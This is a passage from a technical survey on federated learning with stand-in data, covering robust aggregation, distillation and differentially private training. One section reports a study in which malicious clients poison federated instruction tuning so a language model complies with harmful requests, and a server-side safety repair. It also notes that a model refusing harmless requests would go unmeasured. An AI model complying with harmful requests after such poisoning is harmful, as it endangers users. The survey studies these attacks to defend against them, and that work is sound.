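If one root dataset can't represent every client, the system could use several. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides clients into groups with similar data, such as people from the same US state. Each group has an intermediate server that holds a root dataset for that group and runs FLTrust on its members' updates. A central server then combines the groups' results, either by plain averaging or with a method such as SCAFFOLD, which corrects for differences between the groups.

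The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, and half of each client's images came from one class. The ten clients with the same main class formed a group, and the group's root dataset had the same bias. One client in five was malicious.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain averaging | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Wrong labels | 52.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
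| Krum attack | 32.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Trim attack | 32.6% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 50.4% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

In the Krum and Trim attacks, the attacker chooses the direction of the malicious updates to do the most damage. Local root data raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points against these attacks but didn't help against clients that trained on wrong labels. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that a few misplaced scores matter more among 10 clients than among 100.

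The comparison favours FoggyTrust, which had 100 root examples for each of its ten groups, while FLTrust had 100 in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the groups on MNIST, accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3 to 78.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for FLTrust with the same number of examples. Local root data therefore helped only when the server had much more data. The server also has to know which clients belong together, and in this test the class labels determined the groups in advance.

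Rassou and Gonzalez also got CIFAR-10 results that cast some doubt on the original ones. They built on the official FLTrust code but reached only 53 percent accuracy without an attack, compared with 82 percent in the original paper. They suspect that the original experiments used a starting point or preprocessing step that the paper did not report.

A more realistic test used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. The Trim attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8 to 43.0 percent, and FoggyTrust's only from 64.6 to 60.3 percent. Plain federated averaging, which has no defence, did best both with and without attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that weather, light and camera position vary a lot within each landscape, so even a local root dataset may match its group poorly. They trained for only 200 rounds, and longer training might have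 changed the ranking.

### Bending updates instead of weighting them

FLTrust keeps a client's direction and changes its weight. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose BR-DRAG, which gives every client equal weight but turns its update towards the server's:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ + λᵢ g₀

λᵢ = c (1 − cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

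They set c to 0.5, which leaves an update unchanged if it points in the same direction as the server's, mixes it equally with the server's if the two are at right angles, and replaces it with the server's if it points in the opposite direction.

In the two-parameter example, the honest update becomes (0.68, 0.64) and the harmful one (0.905, −0.414). Their average, (0.79, 0.11), preserves about twice as much of the honest client's change to the second parameter as FLTrust does, though less than a plain average would. The harmful update changes less than the honest one because it was closer to the server's.

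Xiao and colleagues ran two CIFAR-10 tests in which 30 percent of clients reversed their updates, and BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 points more accurate than FLTrust. When they removed three classes from the root dataset, BR-DRAG became less accurate but still did better than FLTrust did with all the classes in its root dataset.

However, their formula for FLTrust differs from the original. It replaces the direction of each client's contribution with the server's and keeps only the length. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues put a rule closer to the original into their own system, and BR-DRAG still did better. That rule doesn't divide by the total trust, so low trust scores also shorten its steps.

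BR-DRAG used 3,000 root examples, 30 times as many as FLTrust usually used. It probably needs more because part of the server's own update goes directly into the model. In FLTrust's tests, including the server's update in the average with a trust score of 1 raised the error under the adaptive attack from 6 to 94 percent.

Xiao and colleagues prove that BR-DRAG can tolerate a malicious majority. Their proof doesn't require identical distributions, but it assumes that honest updates agree with the server's direction on average. A badly mismatched root dataset could violate that assumption. It held when they checked it in their simulations, but the operator of a real server can't run the same check without knowing which updates are honest.

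### Letting another company hold the root data

Some servers have no suitable data. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an outside auditor that has such data. The server forwards the clients' updates to the auditor, which scores and rescales them much as in FLTrust. The auditor bases each score on the 30 percent of parameters that are largest or differ most from the other clients' values. Clients also add steps to their training that make honest updates more alike.

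When CIFAR-10 data was split very unevenly among clients and half of them sent random noise, FL-OA reached 63.0 percent accuracy and FLTrust 34.4 percent. Without an attack, they reached 79.5 and 74.0 percent. Much of FL-OA's advantage seems to come from its changes to client training. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, removing those changes lowered its accuracy from 39.4 to 29.3 percent, while scoring all the parameters lowered it only to 35.6 percent.

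An auditor's data can be as badly matched to the clients' data as the server's. The theorem for FL-OA also assumes that the root data and all the clients' data share one distribution, but in the experiments the root dataset was one more client's uneven share. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 382 images, 79 percent of them from one class.

That is a total variation distance of 0.69 from balanced classes, close to the distance at which FLTrust failed completely in the original CIFAR-10 test. Yet FLTrust reached 74 percent accuracy here without an attack. If its root dataset was like the one in the example, it had about 80 images from the other nine classes, compared with about 20 in the original test, which may explain the difference. But the networks and training settings also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

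Outsourcing also sends each client's update to a second company, which could try to infer private data from it. Secure aggregation would prevent this by hiding individual updates, but then nobody could score them. The same conflict affects every method in this section, including those that a single server runs.

### Filtering with letters drawn from a font

Mai and colleagues used server data that clearly differed from the clients'. For the handwritten characters of EMNIST, they drew 900 letters and digits in a cursive font at various sizes and angles. Many EMNIST classes mix capital and small letters, but the font images showed only one form of each letter. For CIFAR-10, they took 900 photographs from STL-10, which has classes similar to nine of CIFAR-10's but no frogs. Training on either set alone gave an accuracy of only about 22 percent.

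The method uses the server's images twice in each round. The server first scores the client updates on these images, using the score adapted from Zeno++, and rejects the lowest-scoring half. It takes the geometric median of the rest and limits its length. Then it trains the resulting model briefly on the same images, with a reduced weight. The table shows accuracy with and without each use, for clients with very uneven data. All versions use the geometric median.

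| Task | Malicious clients | Neither | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | None | 85.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| EMNIST | 30% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| EMNIST | 60% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 71.4% | 67.4% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 61.4% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 44.6% |

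On EMNIST, the combination kept 77 percent accuracy when most clients were malicious, and every other version failed. This is strong evidence that a visibly different dataset can support a defence. However, half of the attackers reversed their updates and half trained on wrong labels. None were adaptive, meaning that none tried to score well on the server's images.

With 30 percent of clients malicious, the filter on its own did more harm than good. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median can already withstand a malicious minority, while the filter also removes honest updates. When no clients were malicious, the full method lost 1.5 points on EMNIST and 3.6 on CIFAR-10.

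A filter based only on direction could fail more seriously. It accepted every update within 90 degrees of the direction that reduced the server's loss. In one EMNIST setting with no attackers, it lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 61.1 percent. The model had settled at a point that suited the font images, where the filter rejected the sampled clients' updates, so learning stopped. The score-based filter avoids this problem because it always accepts half of the updates.

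A client with mostly frog pictures sends updates that do little for the server's nine classes, so the filter may reject its updates more often than those of other clients. Mai and colleagues report average accuracy, which can't show how well the model recognizes frogs, because a model that missed every frog could still be 90 percent accurate overall.

### Poisoned root data

All these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the root data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone has, which could happen if the data came from the internet or an insider changed them. They recommend that employees create and label the examples, which is affordable when only 100 examples are needed.

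A few wrong labels can have a large effect, because each example's push on the model is proportional to one minus the model's confidence in its label. Suppose the model is 95 percent confident in the correct class for each of 100 root examples, and five of them are mislabelled. The 95 correctly labelled examples each push with a strength of 0.05, or 4.75 in total. The five mislabelled ones each push with a strength of almost 1, or nearly 5 in total. The pushes go in different directions, so they don't simply cancel out, but the server's update depends about as much on the five wrong labels as on the 95 right ones. The effect is the same whether the mislabelling is accidental or deliberate, and it grows as the model improves.

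Xiao and colleagues corrupted up to 10 percent of BR-DRAG's root examples, and accuracy fell as the corrupted share rose. With 5 percent corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as their version of FLTrust with clean data. They recommend removing duplicates and suspicious examples and rechecking the data periodically. But automatic filters may also remove rare, correct examples, which would make the mismatch worse.

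When the root data are synthetic examples that clients helped select by voting, malicious clients can also influence the standard the server later uses to judge their updates. Differential privacy limits one client's influence on the result, but it protects much less against a large group acting together.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A mismatch hurts honest clients even when there is no attack. Suppose 98 clients have a trust score of 0.30, and two clients who mix two languages when they type have a score of 0.05 because the root data contain only one of those languages. FLTrust gives these two a combined weight of 0.34 percent, instead of the 2 percent they would have under equal weighting. If their scores were negative, they would have no weight. The model would then learn little from them, so their next updates would probably look just as unusual.

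The developers of these defences sometimes count such exclusions as a benefit. Zhang and colleagues write that FL-OA beat plain averaging in tests with no attackers and very uneven client data, because the auditor removed devices whose updates deviated from the majority. All the removed devices were honest. The gain is doubtful, since they report final accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 79.45 percent with the audit and 79.58 percent without it.

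Overall accuracy reveals little about whose updates were rejected. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes a method that compares each client with the others in the same round instead of using a fixed limit. The method still accepted fewer honest clients when their class proportions became more uneven. The paper notes that its acceptance rates don't show whether clients with little data or unusual data were rejected most often. It suggests placing doubtful clients on probation instead of excluding them permanently, and making the filter less strict when honest clients differ more from one another.

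## What happens when the server trains the model on stand-in data?

When a server uses stand-in data only to judge client updates, the model still learns from the clients alone. If the server also trains the model on that data, the model can pick up the data's errors and lose some of what it learned from the clients. The risk depends largely on where the training targets come from. In distillation they come from the clients' models, while in direct training the server uses its own labels or another training objective.

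### Averaging the clients' predictions

Federated averaging requires every client to use the same network architecture. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) was designed to let hospitals and companies learn from one another while each kept its own architecture. Each participant first trains its model on a shared, labelled public dataset, then on its own small dataset. In every later round, the participants send the server their models' class scores for 5,000 public images, and the server averages the scores. Each participant then trains its model to reproduce the averages, and trains briefly on its own data again.

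The public images don't have to show the private classes. In one test, the public images came from CIFAR-10 and the private ones from CIFAR-100. A participant whose only examples of large carnivores were wolves also had to recognise lions as large carnivores. With ten participants, collaboration raised accuracy by an average of 20 percent, usually to within a few percent of what they would have reached by pooling all the private data.

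Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, moved the training to the server. In their method, FedDF, clients send their models as usual. The server averages the parameters to get a starting point, then trains that model on unlabelled images to imitate the clients' models. With m clients, class scores fₖ(x) from client k's model and σ for the softmax function, the target for image x is

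p(x) = σ((1/m) Σₖ fₖ(x))

and the server minimises

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

where q(x) is the global model's own prediction and c runs over the classes.

Suppose the task has three classes, and the server shows two clients' models a picture of a wolf, which neither has seen before:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A's scores | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Client B's scores | −1 | 1 | 3 |
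| Average scores | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Target probabilities | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |

If the global model gives 40, 30 and 30 percent, the loss is 0.35. A training step raises the score for "dog" and lowers the other two, mainly "cat", without the server having to choose a label for the wolf.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the server used CIFAR-100 images for distillation. When client data was very uneven, FedDF reached 75 percent accuracy after 39 rounds, while federated averaging took 325. When the data was less uneven, FedDF reached 80 percent after 20 rounds, while federated averaging took 104. Lin and colleagues also let the server use images from a pretrained generator, and they report that the choice of distillation data matters little.

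However, their server also had some real data. They held back 10 percent of CIFAR-10's training images as a validation set and stopped each distillation when performance on that set levelled off. A server with only unrelated images would not have this way to tell when distillation had started to do harm.

### Clients that have never seen the class

Averaging the clients' predictions works badly when most clients have no training images of the class in a picture. If each of ten clients has images of only one class, different for each client, each client's model learns to put every image in that client's class. The averaged prediction is then close to 10 percent for every class, whatever the image shows.

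Shao, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher*, let clients withhold predictions that are probably wrong. Their method, Selective-FD, has each client estimate a *density ratio*

wₖ(x) = pₖ(x) / u(x)

where pₖ describes how common inputs like x are in the client's data and u is a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. A ratio near zero means that the client has nothing like x. To set a cut-off, the client computes the ratio for some of its own held-back examples. With a threshold of 0.25, it withholds its prediction for any shared image whose ratio is below that of the lowest quarter of those examples. This also excludes about a quarter of the images that the client does know. The server averages the remaining predictions and can drop images for which no class gets a high enough average probability.

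The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clients sent either only the most likely class for each image or the probabilities of all the classes.

| Classes per client | What clients sent | FedMD | Selective-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Most likely class | 10.7% | 80.2% |
| One | All probabilities | 15.8% | 81.0% |
| Two | Most likely class | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Two | All probabilities | 84.3% | 85.4% |
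| Ten | Most likely class | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Ten | All probabilities | 86.3% | 86.1% |

The filter matters most when clients have very different data and send only one predicted class per image. Sending full probabilities removes much of the need for the filter when each client has two classes, because a wrong prediction can still give some weight to the right class. On chest X-rays divided among four simulated hospitals, some methods without the filter did worse than hospitals training alone.

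A simpler filter would drop predictions that the client's model makes with low confidence. On two of the three datasets, confidence was barely better than chance at identifying wrong predictions. This fits Hein and colleagues' finding that networks are often confident about unfamiliar images.

*FedCC*, published in August 2026 by Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026), gives each client's model an extra class, "unknown". The client first trains on its own data. It then gives each shared image a divided label, with weight α on the class its model predicts and 1 − α on "unknown":

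α(x) = (w_l − w_x) / (w_l + w_u)

All three quantities on the right are based on *entropy*, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The client gets w_l by giving its model a single-colour image, which reveals the classes the model favours when there is nothing to recognise. It gets w_x from the model's prediction for the shared image and caps it at w_l. The last quantity, w_u, is the logarithm of one plus the number of classes the client has barely learned.

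After training on these labels and its own data, the client sends its predictions to the server. The server gives more weight to clients that assign a low probability to "unknown", then removes that class and rescales the rest. Suppose a client with ships gives an image 60 percent for "ship" and 40 percent for "unknown", and a client with cats gives it 5 percent for "cat" and 95 percent for "unknown". Their weights are 0.92 and 0.08, and the combined prediction is 99 percent "ship". If each client had been forced to choose its own class, the average would have been split evenly between "ship" and "cat".

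With one CIFAR-10 class per client, FedCC reached 67.3 percent accuracy, and none of the 15 other methods exceeded 12.7 percent. The comparison did not include Selective-FD. With mild differences between clients, FedCC reached 74.7 percent, slightly below the best parameter-averaging method's 76.6 percent. FedCC's figures come from a vote among all ten clients' models, so an operator would have to run ten models to get that accuracy.

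Both methods probably depend on a close match between the shared images and the clients' data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the shared images were CIFAR-10 training images with the labels removed. If they had come from a different kind of camera, Selective-FD's clients might have flagged all of them as unfamiliar and withheld every prediction.

FedCC has a similar weakness. For a client with one of ten classes, the formula gives an α of at most about 0.004, so even shared images of the client's class are labelled almost entirely "unknown". The client's model therefore learns to distinguish the client's images from the shared ones. When both come from the same collection, it can do this only by recognising the class. If they looked different, it could use that difference instead and call every shared image unknown.

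### Why unusual inputs do less harm in distillation

Direct training would require giving the picture of the wolf one of the three labels, and the model would learn that label as correct. In distillation, the target is whatever the clients' models predict, so any input can provide some information about their behavior. If the global model's output for an image already matches their predictions, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the model.

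Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025), in *DART*, proved a bound that makes this more precise. The *teacher* is the model that supplies the targets and the *student* is the one that learns from them:

student's error on clients' data ≤ teacher's error on clients' data + θ(γ) + (2/γ)√(δ/2) + ½d

Here δ is the average KL between their predictions on the stand-in data. The term θ(γ) is the share of stand-in images for which the teacher's two highest probabilities differ by no more than γ. The last term, which contains Ben-David and colleagues' divergence d, allows for extra disagreement on the clients' data.

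The student can be wrong only where the teacher is wrong or where the two disagree. On the stand-in data, they can disagree only if the teacher's top two classes are close or the student's probabilities are far from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's error is 10 percent, θ is 5 percent at γ = 0.5, δ is 0.005 and d is 0.20. The bound is then

0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45

This bound is too loose to predict accuracy, but unlike Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it has no term β for conflicts between the server's labels and the clients'. Distillation uses no server labels, so the teacher's errors replace β.

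Those errors can make distillation fail. If all the clients' models recognise ships by the water around them, they will all label a picture of a beach as a ship, and the student will learn the mistake. Selective-FD's server drops images on which clients disagree, so it would not catch an error they all share.

Distillation can also fail when the stand-in data lacks some of the kinds of data the clients have. For example, two models can give the same outputs on every daytime photograph but different outputs on photographs taken at night. Even a dataset that covers every class can give some classes too much influence. Shao and colleagues warn that if the shared images favour certain classes, the clients' models may become biased towards them.

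A later test of FedDF shows how much the results can vary. Zhu and colleagues gave the server either a small set of real task images or 250,000 ImageNet photographs. They used two networks already trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). In the ViT, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Clients' data | Network | Federated averaging | FedDF with task images | FedDF with ImageNet |
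|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 80.2% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 52.6% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | ViT | 68.8% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 49.9% | 63.7% | 50.1% |
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 83.8% | 81.9% |

Training on ImageNet photographs severely hurt ResNet-18's performance in the first two rows, made almost no difference to the transformer, and worked nearly as well as training on the real images in the last two rows. Visual similarity can't explain this pattern, because photographs look more like CIFAR-100 than like handwriting.

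Part of the cause may be ResNet-18's batch-norm statistics, which Li and Dai had to restore after training on unrelated images. But the same network did well on handwriting and faces, so something else must matter too. In those two tests, each client held a real person's data, while in the others Zhu and colleagues divided the classes very unevenly among clients. The clients' models probably gave more similar outputs on handwriting and faces, which would have given the server better targets.

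### Training for robustness with other people's photographs

A server may also want to teach the model something the clients haven't. DART makes image models more robust to blur, noise and bad weather. Clients could do this training themselves, but it takes them 1.9 to 21.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the server usually has more computing power. In the main tests, the server ran DART after every 200 rounds:

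1. It makes two copies of the global model, a fixed teacher and a student.
2. It takes an unlabelled public image and makes two altered versions, for example by rotating it or changing its colours.
3. It compares the student's predictions for all three versions. The *consistency loss* L_c measures how much they differ.
4. It compares the student's prediction for the unaltered image with the teacher's. The *distillation loss* L_d is the KL between them.
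5. It trains the student to minimise L_d + 10 L_c, and stops when the loss on held-back public images no longer improves.

The distillation loss is essential. Bekdache and Shanbhag tested each part on CIFAR-10 with federated averaging:

| Server training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 75.1% |
| Distillation loss only | 93.5% | 75.4% |
| Consistency loss only | 19.2% | 17.5% |
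| Both | 92.1% | 80.8% |

A model can satisfy the consistency loss perfectly by giving the same answer for every image. This is an extreme case of *forgetting*, in which new training destroys what a model learned earlier. The distillation loss prevents this by penalising the student for differing from the teacher, even on images unrelated to the task.

Performance hardly depended on which of two public datasets the server used:

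| Server's images | Number | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 92.0% | 80.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25,000 | 92.0% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 92.0% | 80.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 75,000 | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 92.5% | 81.6% |

Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, as CIFAR-10 does, so the mismatch is mild. Images from BigGAN, an image generator, worked less well. They raised accuracy on corrupted images from 70.8 to 73.7 percent but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 89.8 to 86.4 percent. In a similar test with CIFAR-100 images, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 70.5 to 77.4 percent, and accuracy on clean ones fell only from 90.3 to 89.2 percent.

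DART also needs a reasonably accurate teacher model. When clients had extremely uneven data, federated averaging reached only 49.0 percent accuracy on clean images. Adding DART lowered this to 43.0 percent and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 37.1 to 32.9 percent. Results varied by more than ten points between runs, so the drops could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the usual benefit. With FedProx, a training method that handles uneven data better, DART still raised accuracy on corrupted images from 56.7 to 58.7 percent.

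### Fine-tuning on the server's labels

If the server has labelled examples of the task, it can continue training the global model on them. This can bias the model towards the server's class proportions. Suppose 90 percent of the clients' scans show healthy tissue, but only half of the server's do. The global model gives one scan an 80 percent chance of being healthy, or odds of 4 to 1. Training the model until its probabilities fit the server's set divides those odds by nine. They become 4 to 9, which is a 31 percent chance. Distillation would keep the target for that scan at 80 percent.

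Training on a small set can also make the model forget, because the training loss doesn't penalize losing abilities that the set doesn't test. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the averaged model after every round on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, about ten per class. In the table, the harder test has very uneven client data and updates that often arrive many rounds late. The easier test has less of both problems.

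| Method | Server's data | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the server alone | 1,000 task images | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Federated averaging | None | 52.6% | 68.5% |
| Averaging, then fine-tuning | 1,000 task images | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| FedBuff | None | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Feddle | 1,000 task images | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| Feddle | 250,000 ImageNet photographs | 70.5% | 75.9% |

Fine-tuning helped when federated averaging had worked poorly, but it caused a five-point loss in the easier test, where averaging had worked well. The model probably overfitted to the server's small set of images. A distribution mismatch can't explain the loss, because those images came from the right distribution. The transformer improved from 80.8 to 89.3 percent with fine-tuning in the same test, perhaps because the server could change only the parameters added to the model.

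### Searching for weights instead of training parameters

Feddle (federated dual learning), Zhu and colleagues' own method, limits what the server's data can change. The server stores recent client updates, rescales them to the same length, and searches for the best number to multiply each one by. In the tests above, it had to choose only about 20 numbers per round, while fine-tuning changes millions of parameters. The server can emphasise, ignore or reverse an update, but it can move the model only in directions that some combination of the stored updates provides.

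With task images, the server chooses the multipliers that minimise the ordinary loss. With unrelated images, that loss would be meaningless because the classes are different, so the server temporarily replaces the model's final layer with one for ImageNet classes and trains that layer. It then looks for the multipliers that make the rest of the network most useful for recognising ImageNet photographs, and applies them to the whole original model. This assumes that an update that improves general visual features also helps with the clients' task.

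The assumption did not hold on its own. In a CIFAR-10 test with unrelated server images, accuracy was 9.3 percent, no better than guessing. It rose to 81.0 percent when the server started its search from the weights that FedBuff, an existing method for late updates, would have used, and to 82.2 percent with a small penalty for moving away from those weights. Zhu and colleagues also found that task images and ImageNet photographs would change the multipliers in almost identical directions with the FedBuff starting point, but in unrelated directions without it.

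The server therefore uses the unrelated images to correct weights that are already sensible. This correction still helps a lot. In the table above, Feddle with ImageNet was 9 to 13 points more accurate than FedBuff. It also beat Feddle with real images, probably because 250,000 unrelated photographs give a steadier signal than ten real ones per class. The network had also already trained on ImageNet, so the search may partly favor updates that preserve what it learned there. A server might gain less if its network had started from scratch or its clients had medical scans.

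### Restoring a language model's safety

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), by Ye, Chai and colleagues, describes a case in which server training repairs damage clients have done. In federated *instruction tuning*, clients train a language model on pairs of requests and good responses, but some clients may instead train it to comply with harmful requests. Defences that compare client updates barely helped in the paper's tests, because both kinds of client teach the model to answer in detail and so their updates look alike.

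The server therefore repairs the finished model rather than altering the updates. It fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, which pair harmful requests with safe responses and ordinary questions with helpful answers. The ordinary questions are meant to keep the model useful. Ye and colleagues compared three sources for these examples: an existing dataset, another language model, and the damaged model itself. When a language model supplies them, the server prompts it to write both kinds of request and then to respond to each, adding a safety reminder to the harmful ones.

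The experiments started from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with no earlier instruction tuning. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the seven honest ones had conversations from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Safety is the share of the model's responses to AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, that another language model judged safe. Helpfulness is the model's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

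| Model | LMSYS-Chat: safe | LMSYS-Chat: helpfulness | WildChat: safe | WildChat: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 4.19 | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| Malicious clients, no repair | 26.0% | 4.14 | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| Repaired with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 4.11 | 17.5% | 4.85 |
| Repaired with another model's examples | 84.2% | 4.23 | 82.1% | 4.33 |
| Repaired with its own examples | 72.9% | 3.73 | 57.7% | 4.39 |

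Training on examples from another model made the damaged model safer than it would have been without an attack, so the repair also taught it safe behaviour that the honest clients' data had not. Training on its own examples largely repaired the damaged model, which suggests that it could still write safe responses when reminded to. However, its helpfulness fell by 0.41 points on LMSYS-Chat.

The ranking of the sources depends on the measure. On a simpler test that looks for set phrases in the responses, training on the existing dataset gave a safer model than training on the model's own examples (68.7 versus 62.7 percent on LMSYS-Chat). Training on the other model's examples still gave the safest model, at 77.3 percent.

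These scores don't show how well the repair would work on real harmful requests. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, and a language model asked to write harmful requests will probably write direct ones too. Real users may disguise a request as fiction, spread it over several messages or write in a language that the examples don't cover. Ye and colleagues studied only single exchanges. Machine-written text also tends to be repetitive, as the comparisons with real conversations showed, and a safety-trained model may refuse to write the worst requests. A fairer test would use harmful requests from logs of real conversations, which both LMSYS-Chat and WildChat contain.

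The model can also make the opposite error and refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench, and MT-Bench would reveal excessive refusals only if they extended to ordinary questions. Neither test focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. If the server's examples contain only obviously harmful and obviously ordinary requests, they don't teach the model where the boundary lies. The server could add borderline questions with helpful answers, but it would need to know what its users ask.

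## What do public and synthetic data add to differentially private training?

A hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans stores the scans on its own computers. Its software can compute anything from them, but its engineers may not be allowed to look at them, and the finished model must not reveal them. Differentially private training keeps the model from revealing the scans, but the noise it adds makes the model less accurate. Public data can reduce this loss of accuracy because training on them needs no noise. Engineers who can't look at the scans can look at synthetic data made from them instead.

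### Clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, uses clipping and noise as private federated learning does, but it clips the gradients of single examples instead of client updates. Each training step has two parts:

1. *Clipping.* The trainer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
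2. *Noise.* The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size B.

Both make the model less accurate. Clipping mainly weakens the examples that the model gets badly wrong, which are often the unusual ones. The noise disturbs every parameter, including those that didn't need to change. With p parameters, the total length of the noise in the averaged gradient is about

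σC√p / B

while the averaged gradient itself can't be longer than C. With σ = 1 and batches of 1,000 examples, the noise is a tenth of that maximum for a model with 10,000 parameters and as large as the maximum for one with a million.

Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise that differential privacy adds. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy. Each batch had about 518,000 text examples, which kept the noise to about 4 percent of the averaged gradient's maximum size. With batches of 1,000, the same noise would have been 19 times that maximum. Most owners of private data have too few examples for such large batches, so they need other ways to reduce the effect of the noise.

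### A better starting point

The simplest way to use public data is to pre-train the model on it and use DP-SGD only to adapt the model. The model then has less to learn during the private steps. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best model trained privately from scratch reached 39.4 percent accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pre-trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 percent at the much stricter ε = 1.

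More recent work asks which public data to use. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, note that trainers usually give all their public datasets equal shares. Their method, DP-MixMin, learns the shares from the private data:

1. It trains a small model fᵢ on each public dataset.
2. It sets aside part of the private data and combines the small models' predictions there, using weights λᵢ that add up to 1: f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x).
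3. It computes how the error changes with each weight, clips and adds noise as in DP-SGD, and multiplies each λᵢ by exp(−η gᵢ), where gᵢ is the noisy gradient and η the step size. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and repeats the step.
4. It pre-trains the real model on the public datasets in these proportions, then fine-tunes it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

If two datasets start with equal weights, η is 0.5 and the noisy gradient is (−1, 1), the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The noise does little harm because it affects only one number per dataset. Each person's records enter only one of the two private stages, so the overall ε is the larger of the two stages' values rather than their sum.

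One test used about 80,000 emails sent by 148 employees of the energy company Enron as the private data and 16 text collections as the public data. The table gives *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts real emails better.

| Public mixture | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Best of several random mixtures | 20.5 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| Learned with DP-MixMin | 16.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

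The learned mixture at ε = 1 beat equal shares at ε = 5, so choosing better public data helped more than loosening the privacy guarantee. Finding the mixture weights took 30 percent of the private data. With 10 percent, perplexity at ε = 1 averaged 18.0 but varied a lot between runs.

The choice of public data can reveal information about the private records. Chen and colleagues attacked the weights learned for a set of chest X-ray tasks and found leakage corresponding to an ε of up to 5.6 without noise and at most 0.13 with it.

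### A smaller space for the noise

Public data can also reduce the number of directions that need noise. The trainer computes gradients on public examples, finds the k directions that account for most of them, and keeps only the part of each private gradient in those directions. With a million parameters and k = 100, the noise vector is 100 times shorter. But the model can't learn from the parts of the private gradients outside those directions. This is probably why using CIFAR-100 photographs as public data ruined the chest X-ray model in Gu and colleagues' tests of gradient subspace distance.

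Another option is to freeze a publicly trained network and train only a new final layer, which is called *linear probing*. Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, tested it on satellite photographs in 45 classes. The final layer has about 23,000 of the network's tens of millions of weights. At every privacy level they tested, linear probing beat private fine-tuning of the whole network by more than 50 percent. Without privacy, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate, at 93.6 percent against 91.7 percent for linear probing.

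A trainer can add a small number of new parameters throughout a language model and train only those. *DP-SelFT* (2026) selects where in the model to apply the noisy updates, and it produced more accurate models than existing methods under the same privacy guarantee.

### Public gradients in every step

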